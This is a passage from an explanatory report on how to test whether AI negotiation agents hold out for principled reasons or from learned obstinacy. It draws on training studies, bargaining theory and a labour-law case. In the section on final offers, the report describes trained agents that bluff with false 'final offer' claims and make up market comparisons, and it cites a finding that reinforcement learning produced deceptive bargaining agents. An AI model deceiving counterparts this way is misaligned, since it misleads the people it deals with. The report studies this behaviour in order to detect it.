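Liang and Xu then removed the cost of delay altogether. They took the discount factors and all mention of patience and time pressure out of the prompts, and stopped discounting the payoffs, but kept the ten-round cap. They compared 540 of these negotiations with 540 in which delay cost both sides 10 percent a round:

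| | Delay costs 10% a round | Delay costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds to agreement | 3.39 | 4.02 |
| Agreed in the first round | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Share of possible surplus achieved, before discounting | 95.2% | 94.9% |
| Buyer's share of the surplus | 51.5% | 54.1% |

When new prompts removed both the penalty for delay and the language about time pressure, weak, middling and strong models all negotiated for longer, while the value of the deals and how it was divided did not change significantly. Longer talks are reasonable when delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal. But the new prompts differed from the old ones in several ways, so the models may have been responding to the missing language about time pressure rather than the missing penalty. A tester could check this by keeping the wording the same and changing only the discount factor, for example from 0.9 to 1.

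Talks also took fewer rounds with more reasoning. GPT-5.2 took 2.95 rounds at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.53 at its highest. But when the deadline was in real time, more reasoning could be a handicap, as it was for Qwen3-8B.

### Which checks to run, and in what order

A tester can find out why a seller refuses late bids by first giving the seller the clearest possible information about the deadline and then removing it. The test replays a transcript in which six exchanges have taken 240 seconds and the buyer has just bid $75,000. The instructions include all the facts from the opening example, such as the 40 seconds each exchange takes.

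Each check compares a version with four exchanges left, where the seller should refuse, and one with a single exchange left, where it should accept:

1. Turn limit. The instructions give the number of exchanges left, four or one.
2. Visible clock. A line above the bid gives the time left, 160 or 40 seconds.
3. Urgency cue. A line above the bid warns that the deadline is close, but only in the version with one exchange left.
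4. No cue. The instructions give only the total time, 400 or 280 seconds, and the agent has to work out the rest.

The early version must not include the urgency cue. If both versions include it, as every turn of the hiring negotiations did, an agent that follows the cue will accept equally often in both and seem not to respond to time.

In the table, "yes" means that the seller accepts $75,000 much more often with one exchange left than with four:

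| Turn limit | Visible clock | Urgency cue | No cue | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keeps track of time and acts on it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Uses the time left if it can see it, but doesn't work it out |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Can hurry, but doesn't treat a low number of seconds as a reason to |
| Yes | No | No | No | Responds only to a count of exchanges |
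| No | No | No | No | Rigid towards time, or unable to close a deal |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest comes closest to the second row. A clock in the prompt may be enough to get an agent like that to concede without retraining. Sehgal and colleagues likewise recommend making information about time part of an agent's design instead of assuming the model will keep track of it.

Two extra bids help to interpret the results. The seller should accept $80,000 however much time is left, so an agent in the last row that accepts it can close a deal and probably just doesn't adjust to the time left. The seller should never accept $59,000. If an agent accepts it when the deadline is close, the pressure has made it accept anything, so accepting the $75,000 bid doesn't show good judgement about time.

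## Comparing the agent before and after training

The tests described so far can show that a finished agent is rigid, but not how it became rigid. A seller that demands $95,000 regardless of its fallback may have learned to do so in negotiation training, or it may have started from a language model that already ignored such facts. To find out which, a tester runs the same tests on the model before negotiation training, on the copies saved during training and on the finished agent.

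### The same tests at every stage

Suppose the machine's value to the seller rises from $60,000 to $70,000, and the buyer is the single-offer one for whom the predicted slope is one half. Three agents might produce these invented slopes:

| Agent | Before training | Halfway | Finished | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.02 | Training removed the response |
| B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | The model was rigid from the start |
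| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Rigidity was a passing phase |

Only the slopes distinguish the three agents. The average reward could rise steadily for all of them, since each may be learning to get better prices from the training buyer.

The versions should differ only in their training. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) is a good example, although its subject isn't bargaining. It runs the same game tests on five public versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, from the base model through three stages of further training to the released assistant. All five have the same architecture and vocabulary. The researchers gave every version a text to complete, because if the prompt format had differed between versions, its effect could have looked like an effect of training. They also tested the four later versions in chat format.

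Comparing two versions of the agent takes more runs than testing one, because the difference between two slopes includes error from four averages instead of two. Detecting that a $5,000 response has disappeared between versions takes 21 runs per scenario for each version, while detecting the response in a single version takes 11.

Each version should negotiate with the opponent used in training and with one it has never met. Suppose the training buyer accepts any price up to $100,000, so the predicted slope is zero, and the unfamiliar buyer is the single-offer buyer, whose behavior the instructions describe. A seller that still demands $100,000 from the second buyer has carried over a habit that is no longer profitable.

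Even a clear fall in the slope doesn't show which part of the training caused it. To show that the reward caused the fall, a tester would need to train a second copy of the agent against the same opponents with a different reward.

### A buyer's passage through deadlock

The most useful record of demands changing during training comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a buyer, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, against a seller that used the same model without the training. Software stopped the seller from selling below cost. The two bargained over 802 Amazon products, and the buyer could send at most six messages. When a deal was possible, its reward was its share of the surplus:

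reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

A buyer that paid $70,000 for the machine would score 30/40, or 0.75. Talks that ended without a deal scored zero, and a bid above the budget scored −1. In each iteration the buyer made eight attempts at each of 64 products, and training made it more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the average for their product.

Its behaviour went through four phases:

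| Iterations | Opening bids | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Start near the budget, then fall sharply | Reward rises as prices fall |
| 12–20 | Reach a low point | Deadlock, with the fewest deals of the run; reward levels off |
| 20–30 | Rise slightly | Deals and reward recover |
| 30–60 | Fall again | About 90 percent of possible deals close, after longer talks |

During the deadlock, the reward stayed almost flat while the deal rate collapsed, because a few very cheap deals made up for the many talks that earned nothing.

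Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. That may be right, but the seller's model never changed, so the buyer may also have learned which low bids that seller would eventually accept. Repeating the same bids without the persuasive messages would help separate the two explanations.

A tester can't infer the buyer's slopes from how well it seems to negotiate. The buyer might seem obstinate to someone who saw only iteration 16 and skilled to someone who saw only iteration 60. Yet the deadlocked buyer at iteration 16 might have opened at $10 with a budget of $56 and at $15 with a budget of $84, while the successful buyer at iteration 60 opened at $10 with both budgets. Once low bids win deals whatever the budget, training gives the buyer little reason to take its budget into account.

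### Fewer deals and more profit

Liu and colleagues then tested the finished buyer on 128 new products, against both the training seller and an unfamiliar one, GPT-5.4:

| Buyer | Deals with training seller | Reward | Deals with GPT-5.4 seller | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 0.01 | 61% | −0.27 |
| After training | 92% | 0.77 | 75% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 0.40 | 91% | 0.18 |

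The trained buyer closed far fewer deals with the unfamiliar seller than the GPT-5.4 buyer did, but still earned more than twice as much. The trained buyer's reward of 0.41 would be worth about $16,300 per negotiation on the $40,000 surplus in the machine sale, and the GPT-5.4 buyer's 0.18 would be worth about $7,300.

The paper gives 0.41 as both the average reward and the buyer's share in completed deals, but the two can't be equal when a quarter of the talks earned nothing. If 0.41 is the share per deal, the average reward is about 0.31, and the same correction lowers GPT-5.4's figure to 0.17. The trained buyer is well ahead on either reading, so its larger share per deal more than made up for its lower deal rate.

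But a profitable buyer can still be rigid. It might pay $70,000 for the machine every time. If its budget rises from $100,000 to $120,000, its reward rises from 0.75 to 0.83, even though its behavior and its deal rate haven't changed.

The trained buyer evidently paid more to a stubborn seller than to the ordinary one. When the seller was instructed to refuse almost every offer, the buyer closed 40 percent of deals and kept at most about a third of the surplus in them, compared with 84 percent in its deals with the ordinary seller. This looks like evidence that the buyer responded to its situation, but a buyer that follows a fixed schedule, like the late conceder described earlier, would also pay more if the talks ran longer. A tester would therefore have to compare the buyer's bids to the two sellers in the same round.

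The buyer also stopped losing money when no price suited both sides, and its average reward in those cases rose from −0.44 to nearly zero. But a buyer that never exceeds its budget scores zero in every such case, whether or not it recognises that no deal is possible.

The study never varied the budget, the seller's cost or the number of turns on its own, and it gave the buyer no outside option with a stated value. Products differed in several ways at once. One product, a cologne, had a list price of $70 and a budget of $56. If budgets generally rise with list prices, a buyer that bids a fraction of the list price will seem to follow its budget. Only the untrained and finished versions negotiated with the GPT-5.4 seller, so it is unknown whether the deadlocked version would have held out against it too.

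The missing budget test would take little work. A tester could offer the same cologne, at the same list price, to buyers with budgets of $40 and $56, and repeat this with copies of the agent saved at iterations 0, 12, 16, 30 and 60.

### Final offers that aren't final

In the cologne negotiation, the buyer model opened at $50 before training, revealed its $56 limit and paid all of it. After training, the same model bid $10, then $25, then $30. With the last bid it said, "I can go no higher," although it could have paid another $26. The seller accepted the $30.

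Claims like this became more common during training in a study by Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of negotiation, including buying items listed on Craigslist. For that task, the model first imitated example negotiations, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward based on the final price.

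The researchers measured bids relative to the gap between the buyer's target and the listing price. For an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, the average bids at each stage would be:

| Stage | First bid | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

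Hua and colleagues describe the result as more selective concession. The finished buyer does stay below its target for longer, but it isn't immobile. By its fourth bid it has come up by $98, compared with $27 for the untrained model. (The later averages cover only the talks that lasted that long.)

Over the same training, the share of the buyer's messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3 percent. By another count in the paper, firm language rose from 3 percent before training to 23 percent after, so the level seems to depend on which phrases one counts. By either count, the buyer said more often that it couldn't move, even though it kept changing its bids.

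In a game where two players divide books, hats and balls, the share of firm messages rose from 2 percent before training to 23 percent after imitation, then fell back to 2 percent after reinforcement learning. Yet the finished agent was better than the untrained one at keeping its valuable items after a refusal. Neither the presence nor the absence of firm language therefore reliably shows whether an agent will behave firmly.

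It does suggest that training made claims of commitment more common, probably because such claims were effective against the opponents in training. A buyer's agent shouldn't assume these claims are true. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for bargaining profit produced deceptive agents in several training set-ups, and Hua and colleagues' buyer made up market comparisons it had no data for.

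A tester can check whether "final offer" means anything from a particular seller by comparing how often the seller says it at $88,000 when the machine is worth $60,000 to the seller and when it is worth $87,000. If the rates are equal, the phrase carries no information about the seller's limit. The tester then has the buyer refuse and records how often the seller's next ask is lower. A seller that calls $88,000 final and then asks for $84,000 was bluffing, but on that evidence it isn't rigid. If the seller holds its price, the tester needs further tests to find out why.

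After Hua and colleagues' training, the share of job negotiation agreements that gave the worker its first-choice workplace rose from 39 percent to between 68 and 72 percent. This is the best sign that the training made demands follow private preferences. If first choices differ between scenarios, an agent that always asked for the same workplace could not have produced that increase.

The meeting-scheduling results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. After training, the agent arranged meetings in 74 percent of cases, down from 92 percent, and got its best available slot in 38 percent, up from 16. But the researchers had already trained the "before" model to bargain over prices, so part of the difference could come from that earlier training.

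### When training pushes towards agreement

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make an agent hold out for more. Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models in two steps. The models first imitated negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then learned by reinforcement against GPT-4.1. The table shows the larger model's results against GPT-4.1 when a deal was possible. The last column multiplies the deal rate by the share of the surplus:

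| Role and stage | Deals | Share of surplus in deals | Share over all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, before training | 97% | 39% | 38% |
| Seller, after imitation | 49% | 58% | 29% |
| Seller, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 40% | 40% |
| Buyer, before training | 97% | 23% | 23% |
| Buyer, after imitation | 72% | 45% | 32% |
| Buyer, after reinforcement learning | 96% | 22% | 21% |

Imitation made the model bargain harder in both roles. The buyer gained by holding out, but the seller lost so many deals that it ended up with less than before.

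Reinforcement learning then undid almost all of this. Bergemann and colleagues blame the profit part of the reward, which was zero for both walking away and selling at a loss, so that only a deal could earn more. However, Liu and colleagues also gave zero for no deal, and their buyer became tougher. The two studies used different opponents, and up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points in Bergemann and colleagues' reward came from valid formatting and consistent offers. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), where models deliberate to reach a shared answer, training with zero reward for failed talks raised agreement from about 92 to 97 percent. So a tester can't predict whether training will produce a stubborn agent just from knowing that the reward for no deal is zero.

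The points for consistency could encourage rigidity. An agent lost a quarter of a point if it accepted a worse offer than one it had refused earlier. Suppose the seller of the machine turns down $72,000, and the buyer's last bid before the deadline is $69,000. If the seller accepts, it gains 9/40, or about 0.23 points, for profit and loses 0.25 for inconsistency. It scores higher by letting the talks fail, although it gives up $9,000. An agent trained this way might learn to ignore deadlines, or the loss of a rival offer, because a sensible response to either can mean accepting less than it refused earlier.

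Testing against o3-mini, the unfamiliar opponent in this study, revealed a weakness that testing against the familiar one, GPT-4.1, did not. When no deal could benefit both sides, the smaller model as seller agreed to a loss in 4 percent of talks with GPT-4.1, both before training and at the end of it. With o3-mini, the rate rose from 4 to 6.5 percent over the same period. After imitation alone, the rate was at most 0.5 percent with either opponent.

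### Whether behaviour scales with an item's value

Bergemann and colleagues also sorted negotiations into five groups by the buyer's reservation price, to see whether a model bargained as well over cheap items as over expensive ones. The smaller model's share of the surplus, as a buyer facing o3-mini, was:

| Stage | Lowest-value fifth | Highest-value fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 26% |
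| After imitation | 32% | 40% |
| After reinforcement learning | 7% | 28% |

Across both models and both opponents, the gap between a buyer's best and worst groups was 15 to 25 points before training, 8 to 9 after imitation and 17 to 23 after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the models to scale their bids to an item's value instead of memorising prices. The pattern also held with an opponent absent from training, which supports their conclusion.

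That is evidence against a crude kind of rigidity in which an agent bids the same dollar amount for everything, but it doesn't show that demands follow the agent's own position. The models could look up each item's past prices, so a seller could always ask for, say, 1.5 times the lowest past price. Its demands would then scale perfectly from a $20 item to a $2,000 one, even if it never used its own cost.

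A direct test would keep the item the same and change only the seller's cost. Bergemann and colleagues drew each seller's cost at random from between 60 and 90 percent of the item's lowest past price. For one listing in the study, a hair dryer whose lowest past price was $365, that range is $219 to $329. A tester could run this listing with costs of $220 and $320 at each stage of training and compare the asking prices.

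The existing logs might be enough without new runs. Sellers' costs were drawn at random, so a seller's cost as a fraction of the lowest past price is unrelated to anything else about the item. Plotting opening asks against costs, both as fractions of that price, would give a response slope for the model before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning.

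## When holding firm is justified

Some sellers ought to hold their price, though an agent that stops moving its price after training may have picked up a bad habit. An agent shows principled firmness if it holds a demand for a reason and changes the demand when that reason no longer applies. It shows learned obstinacy if it holds a demand because training rewarded holding, whether or not the present situation gives it a reason to. In both cases the agent might ask for $80,000 in every round, so to tell them apart, a tester needs to know which reasons can justify holding a demand and which change in the facts would remove each reason.

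### Binding oneself

A bargainer can sometimes get a better price by giving up its freedom to accept a worse one. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to them. A seller who has seen the bet must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

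The seller of the machine could do the same by signing a contract to pay a third party $35,000 if it accepts less than $90,000. A sale at $89,000 would leave the seller with $54,000, so it would rather keep the machine, which is worth $60,000. A buyer that understands the contract will pay $90,000, because it still gains $10,000 at that price.

If unbreakable commitments were free, a seller that committed first could demand just under the buyer's known limit of $100,000, whether the machine was worth $60,000 or $70,000 to the seller. Its demand would rise dollar for dollar with the buyer's limit but wouldn't change with its own fallback. A tester who varied only the machine's value to the seller would wrongly call this seller rigid.

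A real commitment works only if the buyer sees and believes it. A seller agent secretly instructed never to go below $90,000 gives up flexibility and gains nothing. The commitment must also be hard to undo. Here the buyer could undo it by offering the third party $1,000 to cancel the contract and threatening to pay the full $90,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The two sides also must not commit to incompatible prices. If the buyer signs a contract never to pay more than $70,000 before it learns of the seller's contract, no sale is possible, although both could have gained from one.

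Most commitments rest on reputation instead of a contract. A firm that sells many machines may refuse a discount because other buyers would hear of it and want the same. Schelling points out that this commitment works only if outsiders can learn both the original offer and the final price. The seller should therefore be firmer when its prices are public than when both sides have agreed to keep them secret. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) turns Schelling's idea into a formal model, in which a side's ability to commit comes from the cost of conceding and depends on what both sides demand.

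Schelling also warns that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. But a tester can check whether the agent stops holding firm once the commitment ends. If the third party cancels the contract and the seller still refuses $89,000, the seller needs some other reason for refusing.

### One price for each buyer

A seller can also have good reason to hold its price when it doesn't know the buyer's limit. *Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983) proved that a seller able to commit to any selling policy should quote each buyer a single price and refuse to change it. Shapira and colleagues recall this classical result. In the basic model, buyers arrive one at a time, keep their limits private and care only about their average gain.

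Suppose the buyer's limit could be anything from $60,000 to $100,000, with every figure equally likely. As in the sealed-bid case, the seller has to weigh a higher price against lost sales. Riley and Zeckhauser's condition for the best price p is

p − (1 − F(p)) / f(p) = v

Here v is what the seller has if the buyer refuses, F(p) is the chance that the buyer's limit is below p, and f(p) measures how densely the possible limits lie around p. In thousands of dollars, 1 − F(p) is (100 − p)/40 and f(p) is 1/40, so the fraction equals 100 − p and the condition becomes

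2p − 100 = v

The best price is $80,000 when the machine is worth $60,000 to the seller, and $85,000 when it is worth $70,000. The earlier tests with a single-offer buyer led to the same two prices. Riley and Zeckhauser also show that no series of concessions can do better, even if the seller can make as many offers as it likes.

Concessions reduce the seller's average gain because buyers anticipate them. At a fixed price of $80,000, the seller has an even chance of gaining $20,000, or $10,000 on average. Suppose it instead asks for $85,000 and, if the buyer refuses, is equally likely to drop to $75,000 or end the talks. A buyer with a limit of $92,000 would gain $7,000 by accepting at once but an average of $8,500 by refusing, from an even chance of gaining $17,000, so it refuses. Only buyers with limits above $95,000 accept the first price, and the seller's average gain falls to about $6,900.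 If the seller is certain to come down, every buyer waits for $75,000, and the average gain is about $9,400.

A seller that holds its price gives up some worthwhile sales so that other buyers will take its first price seriously. Once a buyer has refused $80,000, the seller knows that the buyer's limit is below that figure. The seller's best price for this buyer is now $70,000, which has an even chance of being accepted and would bring in $5,000 on average. But if buyers expect that price cut, one with a limit of $85,000 will refuse $80,000 and wait for it. Anyone who reads the log of just one failed negotiation will see a seller that seems to be giving up money for no reason.

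The right demand is therefore flat within a negotiation and responsive across negotiations. The table compares the fixed-price seller with two sellers that ignore the machine's value, giving asks in rounds 1, 4 and 7 in thousands of dollars:

| Seller | Machine worth 60 | Machine worth 70 | Moves within a negotiation | Moves across negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price seller | 80, 80, 80 | 85, 85, 85 | No | Yes |
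| Seller with a habit of asking for 80 | 80, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80 | No | No |
| Seller on a fixed schedule of concessions | 100, 86.7, 73.3 | 100, 86.7, 73.3 | Yes | No |

The seller on the schedule looks the most flexible in any single log, but its demands are no more responsive to its bargaining position than those of the seller with the habit.

The habit is also hard to see in the accounts. When the machine is worth $70,000, a seller that still asks for $80,000 gains $5,000 on average, but it would gain $5,625 by asking for $85,000. It gives up an average of $625 per negotiation in this second situation and nothing in the first.

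The fixed price should also change if another buyer is available. Suppose a second buyer, with a limit drawn from the same range, will come in if the first one refuses, and the first cannot return. The chance of that second sale is worth $10,000, so a refusal by the first buyer leaves the seller with $70,000 instead of $60,000. The seller should ask the first buyer for $85,000 and the second for $80,000, without haggling with either. Riley and Zeckhauser also give an example in which the price rises after a refusal, because the refusal shows that later buyers are probably rich.

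The theorem has limits that matter for judging an agent. If buyers are averse to risk, the seller can do better by inviting bids and making acceptance more likely the higher the bid, because they will then bid close to their limits. *Possibly Final Offers* finds that announcing a "final" price and then revising it can help only if buyers are averse to risk, which supports keeping to one price when they are not. The seller can also gain from the option to return to a buyer who has already refused, which raises average revenue by about 7 percent in an example with two buyers.

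The most important condition is that the seller can commit to a price. Riley and Zeckhauser expect fixed prices in large stores with reputations to protect. They expect haggling in a country antique shop, where the owner can't persuade a passing motorist that one discount would ruin the shop's future business. An agent that sells one machine to a buyer it will never meet again is in the antique dealer's position, so the theorem doesn't justify its refusal to lower the price. The same refusal may be sound if the agent handles thousands of sales and buyers tell each other what they paid.

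### Pretending to be obstinate

Schelling remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models what happens when negotiators try to seem obstinate. In the model, each side has a small chance of being truly obstinate, which means it always demands the same share and never accepts less. A flexible bargainer can demand that share too and hope that the other side gives in first.

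Suppose the seller insists on 60 percent of the $40,000 surplus, which means a price of $84,000. The buyer also insists on 60 percent, which means a price of $76,000. Either can end the deadlock at any time by accepting the other's price.

The buyer would gain $16,000 by giving in now. If it discounts the future at a rate of 0.1 per period, each period of waiting costs it about $1,600. If the seller gives in first, the buyer gains $24,000, which is $8,000 more. The buyer does equally well by waiting or giving in when the seller concedes at a rate of 1,600/8,000, or 0.2 per period.

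In equilibrium, the seller has to concede at exactly this rate. If it conceded more slowly, a flexible buyer would give in immediately, so the seller would do better to wait a moment longer. If it conceded faster, the buyer would never give in, and the seller would have no reason to delay its own concession.

Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, derive the general formula from the same comparison. Let a_i be the share the seller demands, a_j the share the buyer demands, and r_j the buyer's discount rate. A moment's delay costs the buyer r_j(1 − a_i), the interest on what the seller is offering. If the seller concedes, the buyer's share rises from 1 − a_i to a_j, a gain of a_i + a_j − 1. Setting the cost equal to the seller's concession rate times this gain, and solving for the rate, gives

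seller's concession rate = r_j(1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1)

With both sides demanding 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.1, the seller's concession rate is 0.1 × 0.4/0.2, or 0.2. This means the seller has roughly a 2 percent chance of giving in during any tenth of a period. The buyer doesn't know whether the seller is obstinate or flexible, so this rate is an average over both types. Obstinate sellers never concede, so flexible sellers must concede at a rate somewhat higher than 0.2.

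The longer a seller holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If both sides start with a 5 percent chance of being so, the buyer's estimate changes as follows:

| Periods without a concession | Chance that the seller is obstinate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 100% |

So even after ten periods of refusal, the seller is more likely to be bluffing than obstinate. These figures apply only to this model, but they show that it can take many refusals to tell a bluffing seller from an obstinate one.

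A flexible seller's behaviour should also change with the buyer's impatience. If the buyer's discount rate doubles to 0.2, the seller's concession rate doubles to 0.4, because an impatient buyer needs better odds of a concession to keep waiting. The seller's advantage comes at the start, when the impatient buyer gives in at once in about 78 percent of negotiations, with the same 5 percent chances. The seller concedes at the faster rate only in the rest. A tester who looked only at negotiations that continued would see the seller giving in sooner to a weaker buyer and might think the seller had misread its position.

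Alternatives can remove the reason for bluffing. Suppose another dealer has offered the seller $78,000, and the buyer can get an equally good machine elsewhere for $82,000. Each gains $18,000 by leaving, which is better than the $16,000 it would get by giving in but worse than the $20,000 from an equal split. Either would therefore leave if it became convinced that the other was obstinate. Because pretending to be obstinate would drive the other side away, two equally patient bargainers agree on $80,000 immediately. Fanning and Wolitzky attribute this result to Compte and Jehiel, and add that it matters most when the possible obstinate demands are few and aggressive. Once both alternatives are known, a seller that was bluffing should drop its demand for $84,000, while an obstinate seller would keep it.

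Experiments support the idea of imitation better than the exact formula. In one that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, participants could face either another person or a computer committed to a fixed demand. They made the computer's demand more often than people who knew they faced a human, which suggests that they saw the benefit of seeming tough. But many still asked for an equal split, and agreement took longer than the theory predicts. In a related experiment, adding outside options reduced the imitation of aggressive demands, but people used those options so often that bargaining didn't become more efficient. In the model, a bargainer who moves at all gives in completely, whereas people in an early experiment often made small changes without settling. A tester can therefore expect a bluffing agent to respond to its alternatives and to what it loses by waiting, but shouldn't fail it for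 missing a rate of 0.2.

### Orders from the principal

An agent may hold its price because its principal, the person or firm it represents, has told it to. Schelling saw this as a source of strength. If a board of directors authorises its buyer to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, a seller that knows this can't expect more. Laws can strengthen a government's position in the same way. When Congress has fixed the terms of foreign aid or a tariff and won't reconvene in time, the other country has to deal with negotiators who have no power to concede.

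An agent that holds firm because of an instruction should stop when the instruction is withdrawn. Suppose the seller's instructions forbid any sale below $85,000 because a lender has a claim on the machine and the loan contract sets that minimum. The agent should refuse $84,000 whether the machine is worth $60,000 or $70,000 to the firm. A slope of zero between those values then shows only that the agent is following its instructions, so changing the machine's value is the wrong test. If the firm repays the loan and removes the minimum, $84,000 becomes a good offer, and the agent is no longer justified in refusing it.

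How the firm words the order also matters. "Never sell below $85,000" sets a fixed minimum, but under "never accept less than half the surplus," the minimum depends on the machine's value and the buyer's limit. An agent given the second order that knows the buyer's limit should raise its minimum from $80,000 to $85,000 when the machine's value rises from $60,000 to $70,000.

An agent is justified in holding firm when it is ordered to, even if the order is unwise. The company may, for example, have set a minimum price that no buyer will pay. The problem is then in the instructions, and retraining the agent would not fix it.

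### A price that seems fair

People also hold out for what they think is fair. Fanning and Wolitzky recount an experiment by Roth and Malouf in which pairs divided the chances of winning a prize. When the prizes were equal, pairs always split the chances equally. When one person's prize was three times as large as the other's, agreements clustered around either equal chances or a 75 percent chance for the person with the smaller prize, which made their expected winnings equal. Both divisions are reasonable ideas of fairness, and some pairs never agreed.

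Schelling explains why a principle makes a firmer position than a number. A union would struggle to persuade anyone that it could accept $2.07½ an hour but not $2.02¼. It can more easily stand by a principle, such as raising pay with the cost of living, that happens to produce $2.07½. The same principle should produce a different figure when prices change.

An agent's standard of fairness determines which facts should change its demand. A seller that wants an equal split should raise its price from $80,000 to $85,000 when both sides learn that the machine is now worth $70,000 to the seller. A seller that considers the going rate fair should ignore that change, but lower its price if similar machines begin to sell for $75,000. A seller that appeals to fairness but responds to neither change may not be basing its demand on fairness.

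A negotiator can sincerely hold a standard of fairness that is biased in its own favour. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people took opposite sides of the same lawsuit. Both sides read the same evidence, but each tended to think a settlement that favoured itself was fair, and pairs whose judgements were further apart were less likely to settle. A seller with this bias might appeal to an equal split when its fallback is high and to the going rate when its fallback is low. Its price would then respond mostly to facts that justify raising it. To detect this, a tester has to include changes that should lower the price as well as changes that should raise it.

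### The line in American labour law

In the United States, Section 8(d) of the National Labor Relations Act obliges employers and unions to bargain in good faith but does not require either side to make a concession. Guidance from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, explains how this applies to employers. Under *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, an employer may bargain hard if it is honestly seeking an agreement, but it may not engage in surface bargaining, which means pretending to negotiate without seeking an agreement.

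The best-known dispute over this line concerns General Electric, whose vice-president Lemuel Boulware gave his name to the late-conceding style described earlier. After a damaging strike in 1946, the company began researching what its employees wanted and what it could afford, and presenting the result as a "fair, firm offer". It said it would correct the offer if the union showed that the company had overlooked a fact, but not merely because the union objected. It also advertised the offer heavily to its workers.

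As General Electric described it, this was a fixed-price policy. Its offers would stay the same during a negotiation, apart from corrections, but be based on fresh facts each time. In *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969), the Second Circuit nevertheless upheld the Board's finding that the company had bargained in bad faith in 1960.

The court relied partly on how the company answered the union's proposals. When the union asked for pension improvements to start with the new contract instead of on January 1, the company said the earlier date would cost too much. It then said it was discussing benefits, not costs, and later appealed to past practice, which turned out not to support it. Finally, it called January 1 "appropriate". A few days before the strike, the union suggested moving money already in the offer to unemployment benefits, at no extra cost. The chief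 negotiator replied that "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date".

The majority said that an employer may still make its best offer first, speak to its employees and refuse to concede. But it may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with such a public show of firmness that it can no longer change its own position. An employer could not avoid this rule by delegating, because the court saw no difference between an employer who goes on holiday after telling a negotiator not to budge and one who stays and gives that order every day.

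Judge Waterman agreed with the result, but on narrower grounds. He thought the company was entitled to make a fair offer and stand by it. In his view, it went wrong by advertising firmness as a policy in its own right, and so telling workers that no argument from their union could ever matter.

Judge Friendly raised serious objections in his dissent on this part of the case. He thought the proper test of bad faith was a desire to avoid an agreement, and nobody disputed that the company wanted one. He also doubted that the company had made itself unable to move, since it had offered an extra holiday and more vacation for long-serving staff in exchange for part of a later pay rise, and had dropped an unpopular exclusion from its insurance plan. The majority thought most of the changes had little substance, but Friendly replied that weighing them brought the court close to judging the terms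 themselves, which section 8(d) was meant to prevent.

He also pointed out that unions bind themselves in the same way. A union that wins a good contract from one firm may announce that it will take no less from the next. Schelling had described union officials who stir up their members before wage talks so that the officials can't settle for less than $2 an hour. A rule that negotiators must always be able to retreat would seem to forbid one of the most ordinary forms of commitment.

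Friendly's other complaints were about free speech, which the act protects unless it contains a threat or a promise, and about vagueness. The NLRB had condemned a mixture of firm offers, publicity and other conduct without saying how much of each was too much, and Waterman's account of the fault differed from the majority's. *Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining* raises a more practical doubt, since the company's method seems, on its face, able to reach the same results as ordinary haggling more efficiently.

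The ruling's distinction between resisting pressure and being unable to respond to a reason is its most useful part for judging an agent. A fixed-price seller should ignore a buyer who simply repeats a low bid, but should consider proof that it has misread the terms of the sale, or a proposal that helps the buyer without hurting the seller. The publicity matters less, because an agent can be unable to change its position without having announced anything, and a public commitment may be a sensible way to win a better price.

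Judges have to infer the difference from a single bargaining history, and they can disagree about it for years. Labor Relations Update's *Hard Bargaining Gone Bad* (2025) describes a dispute over George Washington University Hospital's talks with a union between 2016 and 2018. In 2021, a divided NLRB overturned a judge's finding of surface bargaining. The NLRB later vacated that decision and, in 2024, found that the hospital had broken the law. A federal appeals court upheld the 2024 decision in June 2025, and the hospital asked the full court to reconsider that August, according to Law360's *District Hospital Partners, L.P., et al v. NLRB* (2025).

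## Tests that separate firmness from obstinacy

Unlike an obstinate agent, a firm agent changes its demand when the reason for it disappears. In *Continence and incontinence not identical with keeping and breaking a resolution*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle drew much the same distinction between people who stick to a decision. Self-controlled people resist temptation but yield to a good argument, while obstinate people mainly resist argument and can still be swayed by pleasure and passion. An obstinate agent may therefore still make concessions. A seller that lowers its price every round out of habit, whatever it learns, can be as unresponsive to reasons as one that never changes its price.

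### Responding to reasons

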